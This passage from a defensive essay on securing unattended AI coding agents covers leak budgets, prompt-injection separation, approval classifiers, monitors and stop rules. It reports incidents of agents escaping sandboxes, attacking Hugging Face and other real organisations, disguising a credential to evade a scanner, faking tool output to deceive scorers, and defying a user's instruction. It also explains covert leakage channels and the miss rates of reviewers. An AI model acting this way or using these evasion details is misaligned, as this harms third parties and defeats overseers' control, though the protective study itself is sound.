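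The figure can be zero only if the content, order, number and timing of requests do not depend on anything secret. A trusted program could meet this condition for the registry by fetching a fixed list of packages on a fixed schedule. It could not meet it for the model provider or the merge request, because that traffic has to carry what the agent has read or written.

Metere's monitor combines both kinds of control. It passes text through ten stages that remove or standardise features an agent could use for signalling. It also keeps a running total for each destination, using a method known as a leaky bucket. Each message adds its estimated capacity to the total, which falls at a set rate, and the monitor holds back traffic when the total reaches a limit. Metere tested his own company's implementation and reports zero remaining capacity on every channel that the monitor could destroy. The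 exception was the average brightness of an image. Removing it would ruin the image, so the monitor only limits how much information it can carry.

These results depend on someone having listed the channels. If a recipient can observe a feature that is missing from the ledger, the true k is larger than the estimate and the bound is wrong. Budgets also add up across destinations and over time. An agent with five destinations may have five budgets, and a job that leaks 80 bits a night can disclose a 128-bit key in two nights.

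Leaking even a few bits can also do serious harm. A single bit can reveal whether a certain customer's name appears in the billing folder. The team should therefore decide which facts must not leave at all before it chooses an allowed rate. If leaking even one bit is unacceptable, the only reliable protection is to keep the data away from the agent.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the power to send

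A low-capacity outgoing channel limits how much a hijacked agent can disclose. Designers have also tried to prevent hostile text from controlling anything that can send data. Wang and Zheng use Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for a single context that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Many jobs need all three, so designers divide the job among components, none of which has all three.

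CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses two models. As *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains, a planning model reads the user's request and writes a short Python program that fixes which tools run and in what order. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and returns values, such as a date or an address, for the program to use. Hostile text in an email can therefore change a value but cannot add a step.

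An attacker may only need to control a value that the program uses. If the program sends a report to "the address in the document", whoever wrote the document chooses the recipient. CaMeL therefore also tracks where values came from and checks them against a policy before a tool runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with these policies on and off. CaMeL blocked every attack when they were on, but 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5 when they were off.

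Even the division between the models failed in two of the trials without policies. The user's task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planner wrote a loop that could call each tool as those instructions required. This let whoever wrote the file choose the steps, a choice CaMeL normally reserves for the user.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ sharply. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* calls the reduction on AgentDojo "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports a "utility collapse" when the policies are on. Differences in models and policies may explain part of this, and an operator would do best to measure the reduction on its own jobs. FORGE lowered completion of harmless AgentDojo tasks by 21 percentage points, which gives an idea of the possible scale. *The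 LLMbda Calculus* reports that a different design, RANDORI, achieves near-perfect security without such a reduction.

CaMeL is also significantly slower than lightweight defences based on prompts or filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026), because the programs it writes are usually longer than an ordinary tool call. The delay matters less in an unattended overnight run than in a conversation.

Some attacks remain possible even with the checks on. For example, a user may ask the agent to make a payment according to a document that is hostile. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that four independent systems leave much the same few cases unsolved, and regards these as a limit of tracking information flow in general. The system can establish that the payment details came from the document, but not whether the user should have trusted it, which is again the question of what the principal really authorised.

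The separation can also fail between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes an injection that starts in a database and reaches a second agent, which handles email. That agent's planner receives the message directly and follows it, because it treats its input as trusted instructions. Anthropic warns of a similar mistake with sub-agents, whose output can seem more trustworthy than a raw web page because it came from the operator's own system. Text from an untrusted source should stay labeled as untrusted when one agent passes it to another.

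Staged confinement enforces the division in the operating system. Sandlock can run a job as stages connected by pipes, one-way channels that pass data from one program to the next. Each stage has its own limits on files and network access. If hostile text takes over a stage that has no network access, that stage cannot send anything out directly, whatever the model there decides. Wang and Zheng checked that a stage without permission to read a private folder could not read it, but they did not measure resistance to prompt injection or the number of tasks lost. They also point out that Sandlock does not limit what a stage writes into the pipe, and that the operator has to find a sound way to divide the work.

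The overnight job divides fairly well into three stages. The first downloads packages from the registry and can read only the dependency list. The second has access to the billing folder and the downloaded packages, and can contact only the model provider. The third pushes the finished branch and runs no downloaded code. The registry's operator learns nothing about the customers in the billing folder, because the stage that contacts the registry cannot read it.

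If the tests show that a package is missing, however, the second stage has to ask the first to fetch it, and its choice of package can carry information outside. The team might allow five requests from a list of 64 approved packages. Each choice carries at most six bits, so the run could disclose about 30 bits to the registry, if the timing of the requests discloses nothing more.

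## Replacing the human approver: automatic review, monitoring and stopping

In an attended run, a person decides whether the agent can have a package that the team did not approve in advance. When the agent runs overnight without that person, operators usually have a second language model decide instead. How much protection they lose depends on how well people reviewed such requests.

### Approval fatigue

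In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted about 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August. The high rate does not prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern harmless commands. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans but approve permission prompts without reading them.

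One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, because the agent no longer needed approval for commands that stayed inside it. Users also avoid prompts in riskier ways. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

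Anthropic also tested how well people catch a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once per session, an approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

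The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. The owner of a production database would probably read commands more carefully, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But if the person approving commands was catching only one dangerous command in twenty, an operator who switches to unattended runs may lose less protection than it seems.

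### Reviewing one action at a time

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of tool calls.

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do calls that match a narrow rule the user has written. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
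2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because people can inspect them later through version control.
3. A second model, the classifier, reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons step by step only about the calls flagged in this first pass. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might bias it towards approval, or tool output, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, it cannot distinguish a job number the agent looked up from one it made up.

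Unlike a sandbox, such a reviewer compares an action with the request behind it. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action.

However, it does not enforce a declared boundary. The overnight policy forbids changes to the billing project's tests, but the tests are inside the project folder, so an edit made with the file tool never reaches the classifier. The file system has to enforce that row of the policy.

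OpenAI uses a separate agent to review only the actions that Codex asks to take outside its sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions. Codex takes 9,280 of them inside the sandbox without review and asks to take the other 720 outside it. The reviewer approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials, Codex finds a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stops and asks the user. Codex therefore interrupts people roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this reviewer sees tool outputs and the agent's messages to the user, which give it more context but also expose it to more hostile text.

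### Error rates over a long run

Published error rates for these reviewers vary widely, mostly because the tests contain different kinds of action. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates, using 128 requests written to have a clear goal but an unclear target, scope or level of risk.

| Reviewer and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
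|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, real use at Anthropic | 17% of 52 overeager actions | 0.4% of 10,000 calls |
| Auto mode, synthetic data theft | 5.7% of 1,000 | No figure |
| Auto mode, the study with paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | No figure |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7%, down from 12% before Anthropic strengthened it | No figure |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests from Ji and colleagues | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |
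| Codex Auto-review, OpenAI's tests | 9.7% of synthetic overeager cases | 0.9% of real requests |

Part of the 81% comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. It reviewed 160 of the 253 actions in the test and missed 70% of the dangerous ones among those 160. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and a Claude model did much of the labelling, with people checking. Their result does not refute Anthropic's 17%, but an overnight instruction of one or two sentences may be more like their requests than like a session in which the user keeps clarifying what they want.

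Auto mode also seems to do better than manual approval in real sessions. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety system had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 2.4% of those using auto mode and 6.3% of those using manual approval. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Even a low miss rate adds up. Suppose an agent proposes five overeager actions in a run, and the classifier misses each with probability 0.17, regardless of the others. The chance that at least one goes through is

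1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 0.61

The 17% figure comes from nine misses in only 52 actions. Its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%, so the chance of at least one miss in five actions could be between 39% and 83%.

The calculation also assumes that misses are independent, which they probably aren't. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the branch's history. A vague instruction stays in the transcript all night, so the classifier may use it to excuse several actions. If all five actions depended on the same misreading, the chance that at least one passes would be only 17%, but all five would then pass together, which would happen only about once in 7,000 runs if misses were independent.

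Retries can raise the risk instead. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and tries something else, so its next attempt is not independent of the last. The 61% figure illustrates how errors accumulate, but the actual risk could be higher or lower.

People and classifiers may also miss the same dangerous commands. In the study with paid testers, people refused 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (15%). Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that a tired person reviewing the commands the classifier allows would add less than the separate figures imply.

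The classifier would catch more overeager actions without its second, slower pass. The quick pass alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. If all 400 of the overnight job's permitted tool calls went to the classifier, the quick pass alone would block about 34 harmless ones, while both passes together would block one or two.

### Harm that the command does not mention

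A reviewer may learn little about a command's effects from its text. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean", a common command for deleting build products. A file in the project determines what the command deletes, and in one of their examples it also deletes the source code and its history. Anthropic's classifier can examine a script that the agent writes during the session, because the script appears in the agent's tool calls, but it does not receive the contents of a script that was already in the project.

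Wu and colleagues tested auto mode with GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier instead of Anthropic's own model, so their results are not for auto mode as Anthropic ships it. In their tests, auto mode reduced harm only modestly. On 682 tasks in which an ordinary request could cause damage, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. On 102 tasks with the harm hidden in a tool, the rates were 71.6% with no approval step and 62.7% with auto mode.

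Their alternative, Caper, runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. It takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there without network access, and gives a separate model a short report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves them; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why. Harm fell to 6.7% on the first set of tasks and 7.8% on the second. Caper blocked only 1.0% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones, whereas the same model without the report blocked 61.8%. The reports raised the cost per task from 1.7 to 1.9 US cents.

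Wu and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to Caper, for example with a tool that is harmless during the trial and does damage later. The method also cannot preview everything in the overnight job. It suits builds and tests inside the virtual machine, but a push takes effect on the code host, and restoring a snapshot does not undo it.

### When nobody can answer

Even a well-planned job will sometimes need a permission it lacks. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of Claude Code sessions include at least one denial. When nobody is available to approve such requests, the operator can have the harness refuse them, queue them for a person, or end the run.

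Automatic refusal is the simplest option to set up. *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026) explains how an operator can make Codex reject whole categories of request, such as requests for higher permissions. The message the agent receives after a refusal matters, since some systems encourage it to try other routes. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a stricter message, which tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative, and otherwise it must stop and ask.

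This message is still only an instruction to a model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test of whether models obey it, with each task starting immediately after a denial. A model failed if it retried a similar command or exploited a weak configuration to avoid the reviewer. The Astra model never tried to get around the reviewer in this test. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one model on one set of office tasks and doesn't replace a limit on the number of attempts.

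A queue saves requests that a person might approve in the morning. Codex keeps up to ten recent denials for each conversation, and the user can select one for a single retry. The approval covers only that exact action in the same context, and the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it. These restrictions matter more after a long delay, because the file or branch may have changed since the agent asked. The overnight job's token expires at 06:00, so a queue helps only if the agent can finish the job without the permission.

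Repeated denials are a reason to end the run. After three denials in a row or twenty in total, Claude Code asks a person, or terminates the process if the session has no interface for asking. Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. These limits reduce the number of tries but don't make any particular action impossible. If a reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each dangerous action, and the agent tries three versions of one, the chance that at least one version gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%.

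A job can also end up waiting for a person by accident. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a session that selects auto mode starts in manual mode if auto mode is unavailable. The reviewer may also time out. Codex reports timeouts separately and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action unsafe. The harness should still never count a timeout as approval.

For the overnight job, the team should set the harness to refuse every request outside the policy, record each refusal with the agent's stated reason, and end the run after three refusals in a row. The team could then read the refusals in the morning to see where the policy was too narrow.

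### Whether anything can grant an exception

Claude Code can exempt a command from its sandbox, and Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click could trigger such an exemption. The first version of Claude Cowork had no way to grant exemptions.

The difference affects what a reviewer's mistake can cause. Let B again be the effects that the boundary permits, and R those that the reviewer approves, including its mistakes. A reviewer with the power to grant exceptions makes the limit on a run

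B ∪ R

and one that can only refuse makes it

B ∩ R

With exceptions, a wrong approval can become a breach. Without them, it can lead only to harm inside the boundary.

Codex's Auto-review grants exceptions to the sandbox's limits. OpenAI calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox settings stay the same and the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person. That description is fair if the operator used to approve requests by hand, but if Codex previously ran unattended with approvals set to "never", switching to Auto-review allows effects that the sandbox used to block. The operator could declare that anything the reviewer approves is permitted, but then nobody could tell before the run what the boundary allowed.

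Anthropic's documentation calls its classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". It recommends isolation as an extra defence for unattended runs in auto mode, but requires it only when the user switches off permission checks. An operator who claims that an agent stays within a declared boundary should treat isolation as a requirement in auto mode too, because without it nothing else on the machine would limit an action the classifier missed.

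In the sealed design, any gap in the policy can stop the job. Anthropic advises making the boundary more absolute where users are less able to judge the agent's actions. An overnight run has no user to judge them, so it should still have a sealed boundary, with a reviewer inside it that can refuse actions but never allow actions outside the policy. The team can plan for foreseeable needs by including them in the policy. If the policy includes a list of 64 approved packages, five requests from that list are not exceptions.

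### Reviewing the whole run

Some plans become visible only over several actions. In July 2026, OpenAI described an example involving an internal model that could work for very long periods. While trying to solve a problem, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential so the scanner would not recognise it.

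The same model had also posted results publicly on GitHub against its instructions. OpenAI paused internal access, retrained the model and built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions so far. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

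OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the following several weeks.

The replay is weak evidence for how often the monitor would catch new problems. OpenAI gave neither the number of cases nor the catch rate, and the cases came from failures it had already found. The model also did not necessarily repeat its original action, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction, so a replay without an incident might mean that the monitor worked or that the model did something else.

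The misses were also more serious than "low severity" suggests. In one, without a good reason, the model connected to other machines in its owner's area and tried to reach some belonging to colleagues. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on a machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. Under a declared boundary like the overnight policy, both would count at least as attempts.

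OpenAI's more recent monitors also read the model's reasoning. This helps when a model writes down what it intends, as the long-running model did when it disguised the credential, but less if the model conceals its intentions. Anthropic considers this approach complementary to reviewing actions alone, because an action-only reviewer can catch a model whose reasoning is misleading, while a monitor that reads reasoning can catch a bad plan made of harmless-looking steps.

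OpenAI now uses similar monitoring for customers who run its Astra-class models. If the monitor pauses a task, ChatGPT or Codex may ask the user to review it, but a task running through the API stops. OpenAI warns that false alarms can affect long-running agents. An overnight job should save its progress regularly so that a mistaken stop doesn't lose all its work.

### Records outside the agent's reach

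A person who wasn't watching an agent work has to rely on the log to find out what it did. Ordinary security logs show that a process started or a file changed, but they rarely show why. OpenAI (2026) says that when it runs Codex internally, it also records user prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and network requests that the proxy allowed or blocked. Codex can export these records to a central system. When a security tool raises an alert, an AI system compares it with the original request and the agent's actions and passes its analysis to the security team.

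By default, Codex keeps the transcripts of its automatic reviews in a folder on the user's computer, where an agent that escaped its sandbox might be able to change them. The overnight team should therefore export the record of each event to another machine as it happens, using an account that can add entries but cannot edit or delete them.

A virtual machine makes this harder, because it hides the agent's activity from security software on the host. If the team collected the virtual machine's logs only once an hour, a problem could go unnoticed for an hour.

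The team can combine records from inside and outside the virtual machine. Programs inside it can report each command and file change, but an agent that took control of the machine could falsify those reports. The host, the network proxy and the code host record less detail, but the agent cannot rewrite their records unless it escapes. A push that appears in the code host's log but not in the agent's own log would be a reason to investigate.

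### Stopping a run

A log or an alert does not stop a run by itself, and in one 2026 incident a run continued despite alerts. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a rule for responding. Detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

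The rule makes pausing the default when the evidence is unclear, but it depends on people to carry it out. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* describes the pause as required, but OpenAI says the teams are "expected" to pause.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it. That is a substantial expense for a large laboratory, but it would add less than a cent per run at a company like iFood, whose agent runs cost an average of four US cents each. Such a company would spend far more on staff to answer alerts at night.

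Cost also affects which runs are monitored. Before August, OpenAI did not monitor every run, in training or elsewhere, in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. For Astra, it requires monitoring for every use with tools.

Monitoring of this kind mainly limits how long a breach lasts. Let d be the time from the start of a breach until the system notices it, and r the time from then until the run stops. The breach lasts for

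d + r

Under OpenAI's targets, r can be as long as an hour, and d adds to it. In March 2026, OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents reviewed sessions only after they had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), so it could not shorten them. A sandbox or an action classifier acts before the effect occurs, so when it succeeds there is no breach to shorten.

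Stopping the overnight agent after an hour limits the bill if it is wasting computing time, but comes too late to prevent some other kinds of harm. An agent that leaks an encryption key through its choice of package versions can give away the whole key in 38 minutes, and a single web request can disclose a password in less than a second. Wu and colleagues found a related problem with a system that let the agent undo harmful changes after running a command. On the 682 tasks, this system left slightly more harm than having no approval step (21.2% against 19.7%), because nobody can recall a leaked credential.

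The billing team should therefore rely on prevention for anything it cannot reverse, such as disclosures, pushes to shared branches and actions that affect other people's machines. Stop rules are adequate for edits to the disposable copy of the project.

Since nobody on the team is awake to clear an alert, a program outside the virtual machine should stop the run immediately and let the team decide in the morning whether to resume it. The program should revoke the agent's token, cut the network connection, and then suspend the virtual machine so that the team can examine its memory and disk. Suspending the machine does not cancel work the agent has already started elsewhere. For instance, if the agent has pushed its branch, the company's CI server may still be building it, so the program also needs permission to cancel that build.

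## Boundary failures in 2026 and what each one shows

On June 27, 2026, a security tool at OpenAI flagged scanning inside the company's research network. Staff traced it to agents taking a test of hacking skills, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI have since disclosed further cases. The useful facts about each case are which boundary the operator claimed, which safeguards it had switched off, which control failed, who noticed and when, and what the operator changed.

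### The attack on Hugging Face

Two detailed accounts appeared in August. OpenAI published the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety organisation Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its investigation, so the account of what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from OpenAI alone.

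The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work in its own container, cut off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the system prompts and the automatic reviewer that OpenAI provides in its products.

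The agents still had to install software packages, so OpenAI let their containers contact one internal service, a copy of a program called Artifactory, which fetched packages from public registries. Many workloads logged in to it with the same credential. Every agent could reach the service and the service could reach the internet, so this one program had to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet.

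It had been failing at both for weeks before the attack.

- On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. It tried to make the package service fetch them, and failed.
- On May 12, another agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own. They needed no software flaw to do this, because the shared credential let them write to the service.
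- On May 26, agents reached the internet through the service. Around the same time, an internal team noticed both the notes and some forbidden internet access.
- On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the service.
- On June 27, the responders who investigated the scanning alert found that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The run continued.
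- On July 4, heavy agent activity made the service unavailable. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and took the service offline.

OpenAI then rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the functions it knew to be vulnerable, and resumed testing on July 7. Just after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again. That evening they started a new message board that, according to Wijk and colleagues, required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. The repairs had fixed particular flaws but kept the service that connected the agents to each other and to the internet. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not know about the earlier message board at the time, although the responders on June 27 had already described it.

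About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent had found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them for the others. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer on July 17.

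The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when agents had been back on the internet for eleven and a half days. It concerned unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. Between the alert and that response, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine hosting one of their containers. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

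OpenAI has since removed the package service from this environment and required every workload there to run in a virtual machine. It also shut down the internal research model behind most of the attack. Two independent layers now control network traffic for high-risk work. The same review led to OpenAI's new monitoring rules, including the 30-minute target for alerts.

### Broken tasks and false transcripts

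Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of those discussed on the message board. OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers online, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had never built that check.

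This expectation led some agents to tamper with the record of their own work. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had arranged for a tool to return false output. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. Both statements may be true, because a log can accurately record a tool's output even when the agent has made that output false. The investigators found only small trials of such fakes, but could not rule out having missed better ones.

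### Would production safeguards have detected it?

OpenAI claims that its products' safeguards would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, and gives three pieces of evidence. Its classifiers would have flagged high-risk responses in ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, Codex's system prompt and harness could cut the models' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of its previous level. Codex's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested.

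The classifiers' result provides little evidence about whether an agent stayed within its boundary. ExploitGym tasks require an exploit, so a classifier that detects exploits would also flag an agent that stayed in its container and followed its instructions. Such a classifier might have prevented the attack by stopping the test from running, but an operator could not use it to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking.

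A hundredfold reduction would be impressive if it held up outside these experiments, but with so many agents some would probably still misbehave. If it applied evenly to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would still have joined, and a single agent found the credentials that the others used. This is only an illustration, because each agent would also have had fewer others to work with.

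The reviewer's result is more persuasive because Codex interrupts an agent after repeated denials, so a reviewer that catches most dangerous actions would probably end such a run early. In normal use, however, the reviewer checks only actions that need extra permission. The agents built their message board through a service they were allowed to contact, and it isn't clear that those calls would have reached the reviewer.

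All this evidence comes from OpenAI, which knew what it was looking for and has not published how many transcripts it tested or how often the safeguards raised false alarms. Anthropic's similar check on its own incidents, described below, had mixed results. In July it wrote that its product safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Its later assessment found that one model's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents tested, but the auto mode classifier only two. A new monitor that reads the model's reasoning missed the most worrying incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

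OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in, investigated it and correctly identified what the agents were doing. Better detection would have helped only if staff had also decided to stop the run.

### A result posted to public GitHub

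OpenAI's long-running model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a benchmark where participants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's rules ask participants to submit results publicly as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules instead of the user's instruction and posted to GitHub.

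The sandbox was supposed to block external access. OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour finding a flaw in it, whereas earlier models gave up on the pull request when the sandbox stopped them. GitHub accepts pull requests only from logged-in accounts, so the model must also have had a usable credential. OpenAI doesn't explain where that credential came from.

OpenAI found the problem while monitoring limited internal use. It does not mention switching off any safeguards for this work. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and at least six later record submissions cite it.

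### Tests that were online by mistake

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for signs of internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All the tests came from Irregular, an outside testing company. Their prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring that it uses in its products.

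Claude reached real systems without having to break out of anything. In four of the runs, an invented company had the same name as a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

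The earliest of these runs was in April. Neither company noticed until Anthropic began its review on July 23, and the two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed either. The first search also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. It has since set requirements for outside testers and added monitors that can block actions during a run. METR has begun an independent investigation.

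In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic has since revised this view. It reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after editing the evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not meaningfully change until the evidence became unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

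Irregular found the same fault in a test of an OpenAI model and notified OpenAI on July 29. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that this model also attacked a real website whose address matched the name of an invented target. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes Anthropic's cases as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures.

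### A test that was online on purpose

In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times using seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

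In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to press the maintainer, who refused to approve the code. Another agent posted public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

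Whether these actions were breaches depends on what defines the boundary. The network settings allowed the agents to contact any website, so by that standard the harm occurred inside the boundary. The task prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, and AISI meant the simulated network to be the limit. By that standard the actions were breaches, but only the agents' own compliance enforced the limit, and nobody had told them what they could use the internet for.

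The activity began on July 25. On July 28, AISI's security team noticed through general security monitoring that data was leaving over Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI had no monitoring of the test itself. It is now adding that, along with detailed network controls and checks that each task can be solved as intended.

### Failures after the July repairs

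OpenAI's tighter network controls did not stop the next escape. On September 20, an agent in a training run used name lookups to reach an outside chatbot. Training runs at OpenAI often lack the safeguards used in its products. The agent was online for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough, so OpenAI paused training a second time and set out to strengthen its test security again.

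Earlier that month, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents used a public German wiki as a message board. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* notes that such a case is hard to classify because the agents crossed a boundary without compromising any system. It is easier to judge against a written boundary than by legal or security categories. If the wiki was not on the list of permitted destinations, posting there was a breach, even though anyone may edit it. OpenAI then disclosed six more incidents and a framework for reporting them, according to Gibson (2026) in *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*.

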